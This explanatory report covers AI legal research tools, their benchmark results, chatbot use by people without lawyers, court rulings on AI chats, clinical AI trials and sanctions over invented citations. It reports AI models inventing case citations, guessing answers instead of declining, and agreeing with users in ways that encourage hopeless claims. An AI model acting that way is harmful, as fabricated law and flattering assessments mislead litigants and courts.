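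The model must also work out whether each source binds the court. A sample answer to the trailer question relies on a 2011 Iowa decision. This is reasonable support because both states have adopted the same uniform rules on leases, but a Virginia court is free to disagree with it. A court may also have overruled a case since deciding it, which the text of the old opinion won't show. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a tool that lists later decisions and flags those that undermine the case. Free Law Project has been building an open-source citator with help from volunteers. For legal analysis, OpenAI presumably instructs the model to check whether an authority is still good law, but the model can do so only if it finds the later decision.

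Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. It could still invent a case by filling in a citation from memory instead of from the documents it retrieved. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented cases. A lawyer can catch an invented case by trying to open it, but Free Law Project also warns of subtler mistakes, such as arguments that "quietly hurt the client." For example, an answer could state the law accurately and still recommend conceding a point that the client needs later.

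### How the benchmark grades an answer

OpenAI's launch test used questions from a benchmark described in *Legal Research Bench*, by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI (2026). Fifteen practicing attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions on American law. Each question took about four hours of attorney time.

Each question has a rubric, with 9.4 criteria on average, and the attorneys included only what a correct answer must contain. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. The weighted score is the share of available points that an answer earns. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion and whose cited links lead to the authorities they name.

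The two measures can give very different impressions of the same answers. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and a model meets each one 94% of the time, independently of the others. Its average weighted score is 94%, but the chance that it meets all ten is much lower:

$$0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$$

An all-pass rate of 54% is therefore compatible with answers that are mostly right. In practice, errors aren't independent, because models tend to miss several criteria on the same hard question. Claude Opus 4.8 had a weighted score of 85.4%. Its all-pass rate was 42.9%, but would have been only about 23% on questions with a rubric of average length if its errors had been independent. Astra for Law can therefore reach 54% while meeting fewer than 94% of the criteria.

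Drozdov and colleagues defend the strict measure by arguing that a single missed exception can change a legal conclusion. They are right about answers a lawyer intends to rely on as written. But the measure is too harsh for judging how useful a first draft is, since a lawyer who knows the field can add a missing statute in a few minutes.

Failures in the test were often serious. Across 13 models, about 41% of failed answers missed at least one three-point criterion, while only about 6% failed solely because of a bad citation link. If Astra for Law's failures follow the same pattern, roughly 19 of every 100 answers miss one of the most important points. This is a rough guess because it applies results from older models to a newer product.

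On the trailer question, three models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, met every criterion but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. A lawyer could quickly spot the missing citations in Kimi's answer, but would need to know finance lease law to see what Claude's left out.

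An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, grades all the answers. In a test on 45 answers, its pass-or-fail grades matched the majority view of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. Drozdov and colleagues see no sign that graders favor models from their own developer, because each grader they tried matched the attorneys least often when grading its own developer's models. This is weak evidence, since grading those models too leniently would also produce disagreement with the attorneys. OpenAI's models are not at the top of the leaderboard, which is more reassuring.

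### What the launch result shows

In OpenAI's test, Astra for Law scored 54.0% and GPT-6 Astra with web search alone scored 38.7%. These are almost certainly all-pass rates, although Riley calls the measure an "overall correctness check." With 200 questions, the 95% interval for Astra for Law is about 47% to 61%, so its lead over web search alone is probably real.

The lead may come from a small improvement on each criterion. In the example with ten independent criteria, raising the success rate on each from 91% to 94% lifts the all-pass rate from 39% to 54%, almost exactly the gap OpenAI reported.

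OpenAI also reported that Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on case-law questions and, on a separate audited set, up to 54% more of the target passages in the correct opinions. These gains are relative, so a 24% increase could mean finding 62 cases out of 100 instead of 50, or 31 instead of 25. In either example, the product would still miss many cases. The 54% gain in passages is unrelated to the 54% all-pass rate.

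Vals AI licenses the 200 questions in OpenAI's test, so a developer could license them and tune a product to them, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did. For its own public ranking, Vals AI uses 208 other questions, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The two sets have a similar mix of subjects and difficulty.

In the November 5 ranking of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), four general-purpose models using Vals AI's standard research tools did about as well as OpenAI's Astra for Law had done in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an all-pass rate of 55.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and two Claude models each had 55.3%. The Meta model cost 59 cents per question.

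GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% in that ranking, where Vals AI's tools include a search of CourtListener, and 38.7% in OpenAI's test, where it had only web search. The questions differed, and the reasoning settings may have too, but the similar scores suggest that access to more cases is not enough to raise accuracy much. Astra for Law's advantage probably comes from its instructions and how it searches its index. Drozdov and colleagues also found that models that made more searches were not reliably more accurate.

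Newer general-purpose models can also do worse at legal research. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.1% of the questions, while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, passed 28.9%. GPT-6 Sol's shorter health answers lost rubric points by leaving out details, and the same may have happened with its legal answers.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the area of law. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the questions on health law but only 18% of those on family law, where many people go to court without a lawyer. The family-law figure is based on just 22 questions, of which it passed four, but nearly every model did badly on them. The average across all models was 15.9% in family law and 48.8% in health law.

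Questions about whether a rule is still good law were only slightly harder than average. Models had more trouble reconciling several authorities, for example when courts disagreed or when state and federal rules overlapped, and passed 20.7% of those questions, compared with 28.4% overall. Lawyers therefore have the most reason to be careful with an answer that depends on resolving a conflict between sources.

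### The November results and Harvey's benchmarks

OpenAI released its updated Astra for Law on November 17, the date of the GPT-6.2 system card, so the product presumably runs on GPT-6.2. OpenAI said the product ranked first on Harvey LAB-AA, an evaluation covering 24 areas of law. It used the weaker phrase "top performer" for two other tests, Vals AI's Legal Research Bench and LAB: USCL, which covers writing legal briefs.

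The leader in Vals AI's November 5 ranking still failed 44% of the questions. To match it, the updated product would need an all-pass rate of about 56%, only two percentage points above its September result.

Harvey's original benchmark, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), gives the model a fixed set of documents from a client's matter, while Legal Research Bench requires the model to find the law itself, according to Drozdov and colleagues. LAB also uses all-pass scoring. LAB is closer to what a lawyer does when reviewing a deal or preparing a case file, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can find an obscure precedent.

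Harvey also has commercial ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey's software for lawyers uses GPT-6 Astra to draft documents. OpenAI's startup fund was one of Harvey's first investors, reportedly putting in $5 million in 2022, according to YesPress. Grubel, another company, helped develop the brief-writing test.

These ties don't show that Harvey designed its tests to favor OpenAI, and Harvey has a reason not to, since it has also trained a model of its own. Harvey's *Post-Training Update* describes this model, which was built from the Chinese model Kimi K3, and compares its performance and cost on LAB with those of other models. Harvey therefore has an interest in the success of both its supplier and its own model. Vals AI's ranking is the better independent check because Vals AI doesn't sell a legal assistant,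 although it earns money by licensing questions to interested parties.

Low scores on BigLaw Bench: Research, another Harvey test, partly reflect the choice of hard questions, as they do on HealthBench Professional. Harvey and its data partner Snorkel AI picked American case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*.

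All the evidence on legal research described here concerns American law, so it does not show how well Astra for Law would answer a question about English or German law.

### How AI tools compare with lawyers

Drozdov and colleagues tested only models, so it is unknown how many lawyers' answers would pass their rubrics. The best evidence comparing AI with lawyers is an earlier Vals AI report, published in October 2025. Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about American law. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*.

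These are weighted scores, so they can't be compared with Astra for Law's 54%. Accuracy counted for 50%, the quality of the supporting citations for 40%, and clarity and readiness to share for 10%.

LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the evaluators, from law firms and universities, graded the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, beat the lawyers on all three criteria and came within four points of the best legal tool. The benchmark report still found that human judgment was better on complex questions involving several jurisdictions. Models in the 2026 benchmark also had trouble with such questions.

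According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), each product received one prompt with no follow-up questions, and the lawyers worked from the same instructions and context. In practice, a lawyer would normally ask the client for missing facts. The single prompt also left out the features that legal tools build around their models, so the test may have understated the tools' performance.

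The largest legal publishers did not take part. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the vendors who had signed up for the legal research test later chose not to be included, and the publication asked LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters to explain. Some AI products outscored lawyers on this test in July 2025, but the results don't show how the best-known research services would have done.

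*Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford first released in 2024, found that commercial legal AI tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Retrieval did not eliminate false statements. The study tested tools from more than two years ago, so its rates are not an estimate for Astra for Law.

Models score much higher on tests of shorter tasks. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), the best model was 88.6% accurate on a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Those tasks do not require the model to find and cite the relevant law, which is most of the work in the trailer question.

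| Test | Who answered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, OpenAI's launch test | Astra for Law | All-pass rate | 54.0% |
| Legal Research Bench, OpenAI's launch test | GPT-6 Astra with web search | All-pass rate | 38.7% |
| Legal Research Bench, November 2026 ranking | Gemini 4 Carbon | All-pass rate | 55.8% |
| Legal Research Bench, November 2026 ranking | GPT-6 Astra with Vals AI's tools | All-pass rate | 39.4% |
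| Vals AI report, October 2025 | Legal tools and ChatGPT | Weighted score | 74–78% |
| Vals AI report, October 2025 | Lawyers | Weighted score | 69% |
| LegalBench, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Accuracy on short tasks | 88.6% |

### How often the model guesses

None of these scores shows how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this on a broad set of factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

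The 59% is a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. If it answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer about 16, so about 24% of its responses would be false.

The rate also doesn't apply directly to legal research, because the test measures what a model knows without looking anything up. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the models' research tools, Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 40.0% to 6.8%. A model that would otherwise guess a citation from memory may get it right when it can read the opinion.

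Guessing rates also predict scores on Legal Research Bench poorly. In October, Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, yet their all-pass rates in Vals AI's ranking were close, at 50.5% and 54.8%. Legal Research Bench gives no special credit for admitting uncertainty. If the rubric requires an authority, the answer "I found no controlling authority" fails just as a confident wrong answer does.

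The difference between those two failures matters to a lawyer because an honest admission of failure prompts more research, while a confident wrong answer may end it. A tendency to guess could still do harm when the index search finds nothing useful. Drozdov and colleagues list this as future work, including whether models ask for clarification or refer a question to a human when they should.

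## ChatGPT in the hands of people without a lawyer

People who go to court without a lawyer (self-represented litigants) have to work out which rules apply, find supporting cases, write the documents, meet the deadlines and decide whether to accept a settlement offer. ChatGPT will help with all of these tasks. Since its release in November 2022, the share of federal civil lawsuits that people bring without a lawyer has risen by about half.

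Some people use ChatGPT throughout a case. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes a plaintiff who kept ChatGPT open while the other side questioned her under oath, until the court barred the practice. Robinson's *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (2026) reports that a trademark defendant in Kansas gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to his case files, and that the agent reviewed an expert's report. The use of ChatGPT in deciding whether to sue or settle is harder to observe because people often decide before anything reaches a court.

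### Eviction, debt and other everyday questions

The outcome of an everyday legal problem often depends on local rules and short deadlines, so a chatbot's answer can be accurate in general and still cause someone to lose their case. In California, a defendant has 30 days to answer most civil lawsuits but only 10 court days to answer an eviction suit. A tenant who asks how long people have to respond to a lawsuit could be told 30 days, wait three weeks and lose her home by default. In many states, a small payment on an old debt restarts the period in which the creditor can sue, so advice to "pay something as a sign of good faith" can be harmful.

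Chatbots also apply the law of the wrong place. When reporters at The Markup tested New York City's official business chatbot in 2024, it told them that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Refusing them is legal in parts of the United States but generally illegal in New York. That chatbot is old now, but a chatbot can still easily make this mistake when a user doesn't mention where she lives.

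GPT-6 Astra failed most of the family-law questions in Vals AI's benchmark, even though attorneys had written them with the relevant facts included. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such benchmarks are a poor guide to how well chatbots serve people without lawyers, who describe their problems differently than attorneys do and often lack the procedural knowledge to use a correct answer. The Oxford experiment found a similar gap in medicine between chatbots' test performance and how well they helped people. None of the legal benchmarks described here involves real tenants or debtors using a chatbot, so the size of the gap in law is unknown.

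### How much AI writing reaches the courts

Two studies from 2026 looked for AI-written text in federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

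The 18% is a share of all sampled complaints, including those by lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly treats the whole sample as self-represented. People without lawyers are underrepresented in the archive the complaints came from, because its contributors are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among their own complaints is higher than 18%.

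Georgetown Law also doubts the detector, Pangram, because an earlier evaluation had not tested it on legal text. But Shah and Levy ran it on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and it flagged only one. A second objection is that detectors tend to flag people who write English as a second language. This is harder to dismiss, because lawyers probably wrote most of the 800 complaints.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. It scored each complaint for signs of AI writing, based on how even its sentence lengths were, how often it used words that AI models favor, and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT existed, so the study subtracted the share of older complaints that scored above the same cutoff. That left 13.9% of complaints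 in free prose and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. With other cutoffs, the first figure ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%.

The 13.9% covers the period from ChatGPT's release to September 2025. Shah and Levy's figures for 2023 to 2025 average 5%. The methods differ, but the comparison suggests that people without lawyers use AI to write complaints more than lawyers do.

### More lawsuits, and who is bringing them

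Shah and Levy counted an average of 19,705 cases a year with a self-represented plaintiff from fiscal year 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 in fiscal 2025. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in areas such as patents. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total before ChatGPT.

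Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law offers two other explanations, household debt and the Trump administration's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Debt fits poorly because people who fall behind on debts are mostly the ones being sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Weaker enforcement could have led more people to sue without a lawyer in 2025, but self-represented filings were already about 36% above their old average in fiscal 2024. AI is probably a large part of the explanation, though neither study can show how large.

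### Dismissals, wins and the load on courts

Among closed cases with free-prose complaints, Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of those with complaints flagged as looking AI-written and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs' wins were too rare to compare, at about 3 of 47 judgments for flagged complaints and 28 of 333 for the rest. The flagged complaints were dismissed more often despite citing more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4.

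This doesn't show that ChatGPT made these cases worse. People whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may rely on it most. Flagged complaints also came more often from first-time plaintiffs (79% against 70%), who have less experience of court. And the flag is imprecise. It marked about 17.5% of the complaints in closed cases, compared with a net share of 13.9% overall, so perhaps a fifth of the flagged complaints were written without AI.

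Shah and Levy found little change in results for self-represented litigants as a group. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses at judgment fell from 19% to 13% and wins stayed under 1%. The two studies are compatible, because if about one complaint in six is flagged and those are dismissed 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one point.

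Courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per self-represented case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, but entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so self-represented people are not the only ones filing more. Cases were not taking longer to finish. Opponents bear some of the extra work because they have to answer motions, but neither study estimates what that costs them.

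Some filings also cite cases that don't exist. In a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, self-represented litigants accounted for more than half of the incidents in late 2025, and lawyers for most of the rest. The database includes only incidents that a court noticed, so it can't show how often either group cites nonexistent cases.

### Access to justice and hopeless claims

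For many people, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT is no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil cases, and many people sued there over a debt never respond. Georgetown Law says a handful of companies bring most predatory debt suits and count on winning by default. Filing an answer, even a clumsy one written by ChatGPT, can prevent a default judgment and make the company prove its claim.

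Plaintiffs can benefit as well. Cohen-Sasson notes that if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. A hearing also has some value to a person who loses. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the gains have not gone mainly to the poor. But total filings grew enough that the number with waivers still rose by roughly 30%, based on the study's averages.

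The main reply is that a chatbot which tends to agree with its user can encourage hopeless claims. A lawyer paid only from the winnings has a reason to turn such claims down, and ChatGPT doesn't. Suppose a worker sues for $20,000 and her employer offers $4,000 to settle. If her chance of winning is 10%, the claim is worth about $2,000 before costs, and she should take the offer. If ChatGPT has convinced her that the chance is 50%, she will value the claim at $10,000 and refuse. The insurer Nippon Life alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a case she had already settled.

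The higher dismissal rate could mean that chatbots encourage weak claims, or that people with weak claims turn to chatbots. The concern about encouraging weak claims applies more to plaintiffs, who can choose not to sue and who pay a $405 fee to file in federal court. A tenant facing eviction doesn't choose to be in court, and the greater danger for her is missing a deadline. Both studies cover only federal courts, where few of these tenants and debtors appear.

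### Whether the other side can read the chats

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, so a client can usually tell a lawyer damaging facts without the other side learning of them. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In February 2026, American courts began deciding whether either protection covers conversations with an AI.

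In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents a defendant had prepared with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had lawyers but used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defense. The FBI found about 31 such documents when it searched his home. Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude is not an attorney and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. Heppner also gave up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

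Rakoff rejected work-product protection because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and the doctrine, as his appeals court has described it, is meant to protect lawyers' thinking. He wrote that if the lawyers had asked for them, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite result in Michigan. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), he refused the defendants' demand for everything about a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI in her lawsuit. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a "party or its representative," so she could claim this protection without a lawyer. A person loses it by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. Patti reasoned that using ChatGPT or a similar program was not such a disclosure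 because these programs "are tools, not persons." The demand had also come too late, so the ruling did not depend on this reasoning alone.

| Ruling (2026) | Who used the AI | Did the court protect the chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Heppner, federal court, New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers | No |
| Warner, federal court, Michigan | Self-represented plaintiff | Yes |
| Morgan, federal court, Colorado | Self-represented plaintiff | Yes, but he had to name the tool |
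| Tate Group, state court, Texas | Representative of a company | Mostly |
| Assini, state court, New York | Self-represented defendant | Yes |

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell tried to reconcile the first two in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). She wrote that Heppner was a criminal case whose defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. She also rejected the idea that using a company's servers ends all privacy, since the same would then be true of email. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer adopted this reasoning and blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's chats, but warned him that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could lead to sanctions.

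The Texas ruling fits this distinction less well. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product, and that the litigant was a company, which normally must have a lawyer in court. This suggests the judge disagrees with Rakoff about people who have lawyers, although Texas has its own, broader rule. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help that AI can provide. Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions on AI chats in about four months. No appeals court had reviewed any of them by mid-2026, and none binds other courts.

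There is less disagreement about attorney-client privilege itself. The rulings that protected chats treated them as work product, which is a narrower protection. It covers only material prepared for a lawsuit, and an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her lease before she expects any dispute may therefore have no protection, while the same conversation with a lawyer would usually be privileged.

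Courts have set stricter limits on confidential documents from the other side. Dominguez Braswell barred the plaintiff in Morgan from putting them into standard ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. She allowed only tools whose providers are contractually barred from training on the material and must delete it on request, which rules out most cheap consumer products. A law firm can buy such a tool more easily than a person who could not afford a lawyer. The Kansas defendant who used Codex argued that he had uploaded nothing because Airbnb's confidential files stayed on his own drive. According to Robinson, a magistrate judge ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving the agent access to the files was enough to violate the court's order.

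## What doctors and lawyers check, and who pays when the check fails

Experts can catch a model's mistakes at three points. Before release, they can grade sample answers and so shape how the model responds. Once the model is in use, a doctor or lawyer can review an answer before anyone acts on it, which is the only check that can stop a particular mistake from reaching the person who asked. Auditors can also examine a sample of old answers.

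Astra for Law depends on review by a lawyer, because nearly half of its answers in OpenAI's launch test had at least one flaw. Consumer ChatGPT has no equivalent review, although experts grade it before release and it is monitored afterward.

### A model that checks the clinician

In OpenAI's best-known medical study, the model checks the professional instead of the other way around. The study took place at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The officers make every decision, but each time they finish part of a patient's record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

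*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (39,849 in the paper's abstract). A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

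After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The panel's physicians agreed on what counted as an error only modestly more often than would be expected by chance.

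Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Part of the drop in errors may reflect better record-keeping, because the tool prompts officers to complete their notes and the panel saw only those notes. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis.

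The warnings had little effect until Penda's managers pressed officers to act on them. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved about as often as officers without it would have. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

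A second study at Penda focused primarily on patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Nature Medicine published the results on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

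Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. The trial rules out a large benefit, since the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

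The quality of the records did improve. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The model cost four cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

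Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with making sure she didn't miss what it meant. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the referral, the child could have gone home and still counted as a success in the trial.

The experts also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Yet officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6%. Since full compliance was so rare, most of the unjustified responses must have involved officers following the advice only partly or not at all.

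### When doctors follow wrong advice

Clinical officers in Nairobi often disregarded good advice, while doctors in other experiments accepted bad advice. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20).

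That average includes three vignettes with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 to 28 points on each of the other three. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how wrong advice affected scores compared with right advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

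Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Radiologists might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so these figures are poor estimates of everyday practice.

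Citations are supposed to help professionals catch errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

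In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that people using any product that presents its answers with links, including Astra for Law, may stop checking too early when they see a plausible source.

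### The lawyer's duty to verify

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with how accountable people are for the result. Lawyers are highly accountable for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, including any written by AI.

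In its advisory Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' ordinary duties to AI. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, honesty toward the court, supervision of staff, and fees. The association also expects the lawyers who run a firm to set clear policies on AI. The right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task," according to a passage of the opinion quoted in a guide to AI errors by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A list of possible arguments may need little checking, but a brief needs a full check because opponents and judges will rely on it.

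Some courts also require confirmation that filings have been checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule requiring verification in filings that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a Delaware order that requires parties to confirm human review of AI-written sections. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it. Such a rule adds little to a lawyer's existing legal duty, though a specific question may remind a hurried lawyer to check.

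Invented citations first drew wide attention in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers cited, and then defended, at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects decisions involving invented material, listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, an average increase of five a day. Some of the added cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

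The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. By Vaquill's count, 885 of those involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of these lawyers received only warnings, which the database also includes. It records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, and where it gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

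These figures don't show that lawyers have become more careless, since the number of AI-assisted filings has presumably grown too. They do show that the problem has outlasted the training courses, court orders and ethics opinions that Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford lists in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

### The head of the AI committee

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case over the advance payment of legal fees, shows how an error can get past several safeguards. In January the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. Richard Rollo of the firm Richards, Layton & Finger had signed the brief and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool.

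According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The day after the defendants complained, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of real cases.

In a July 1 letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations of this kind, but Will spared Richards, Layton & Finger because it had a policy requiring review by an experienced lawyer and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo accepted full responsibility, and his clients still won the fee dispute.

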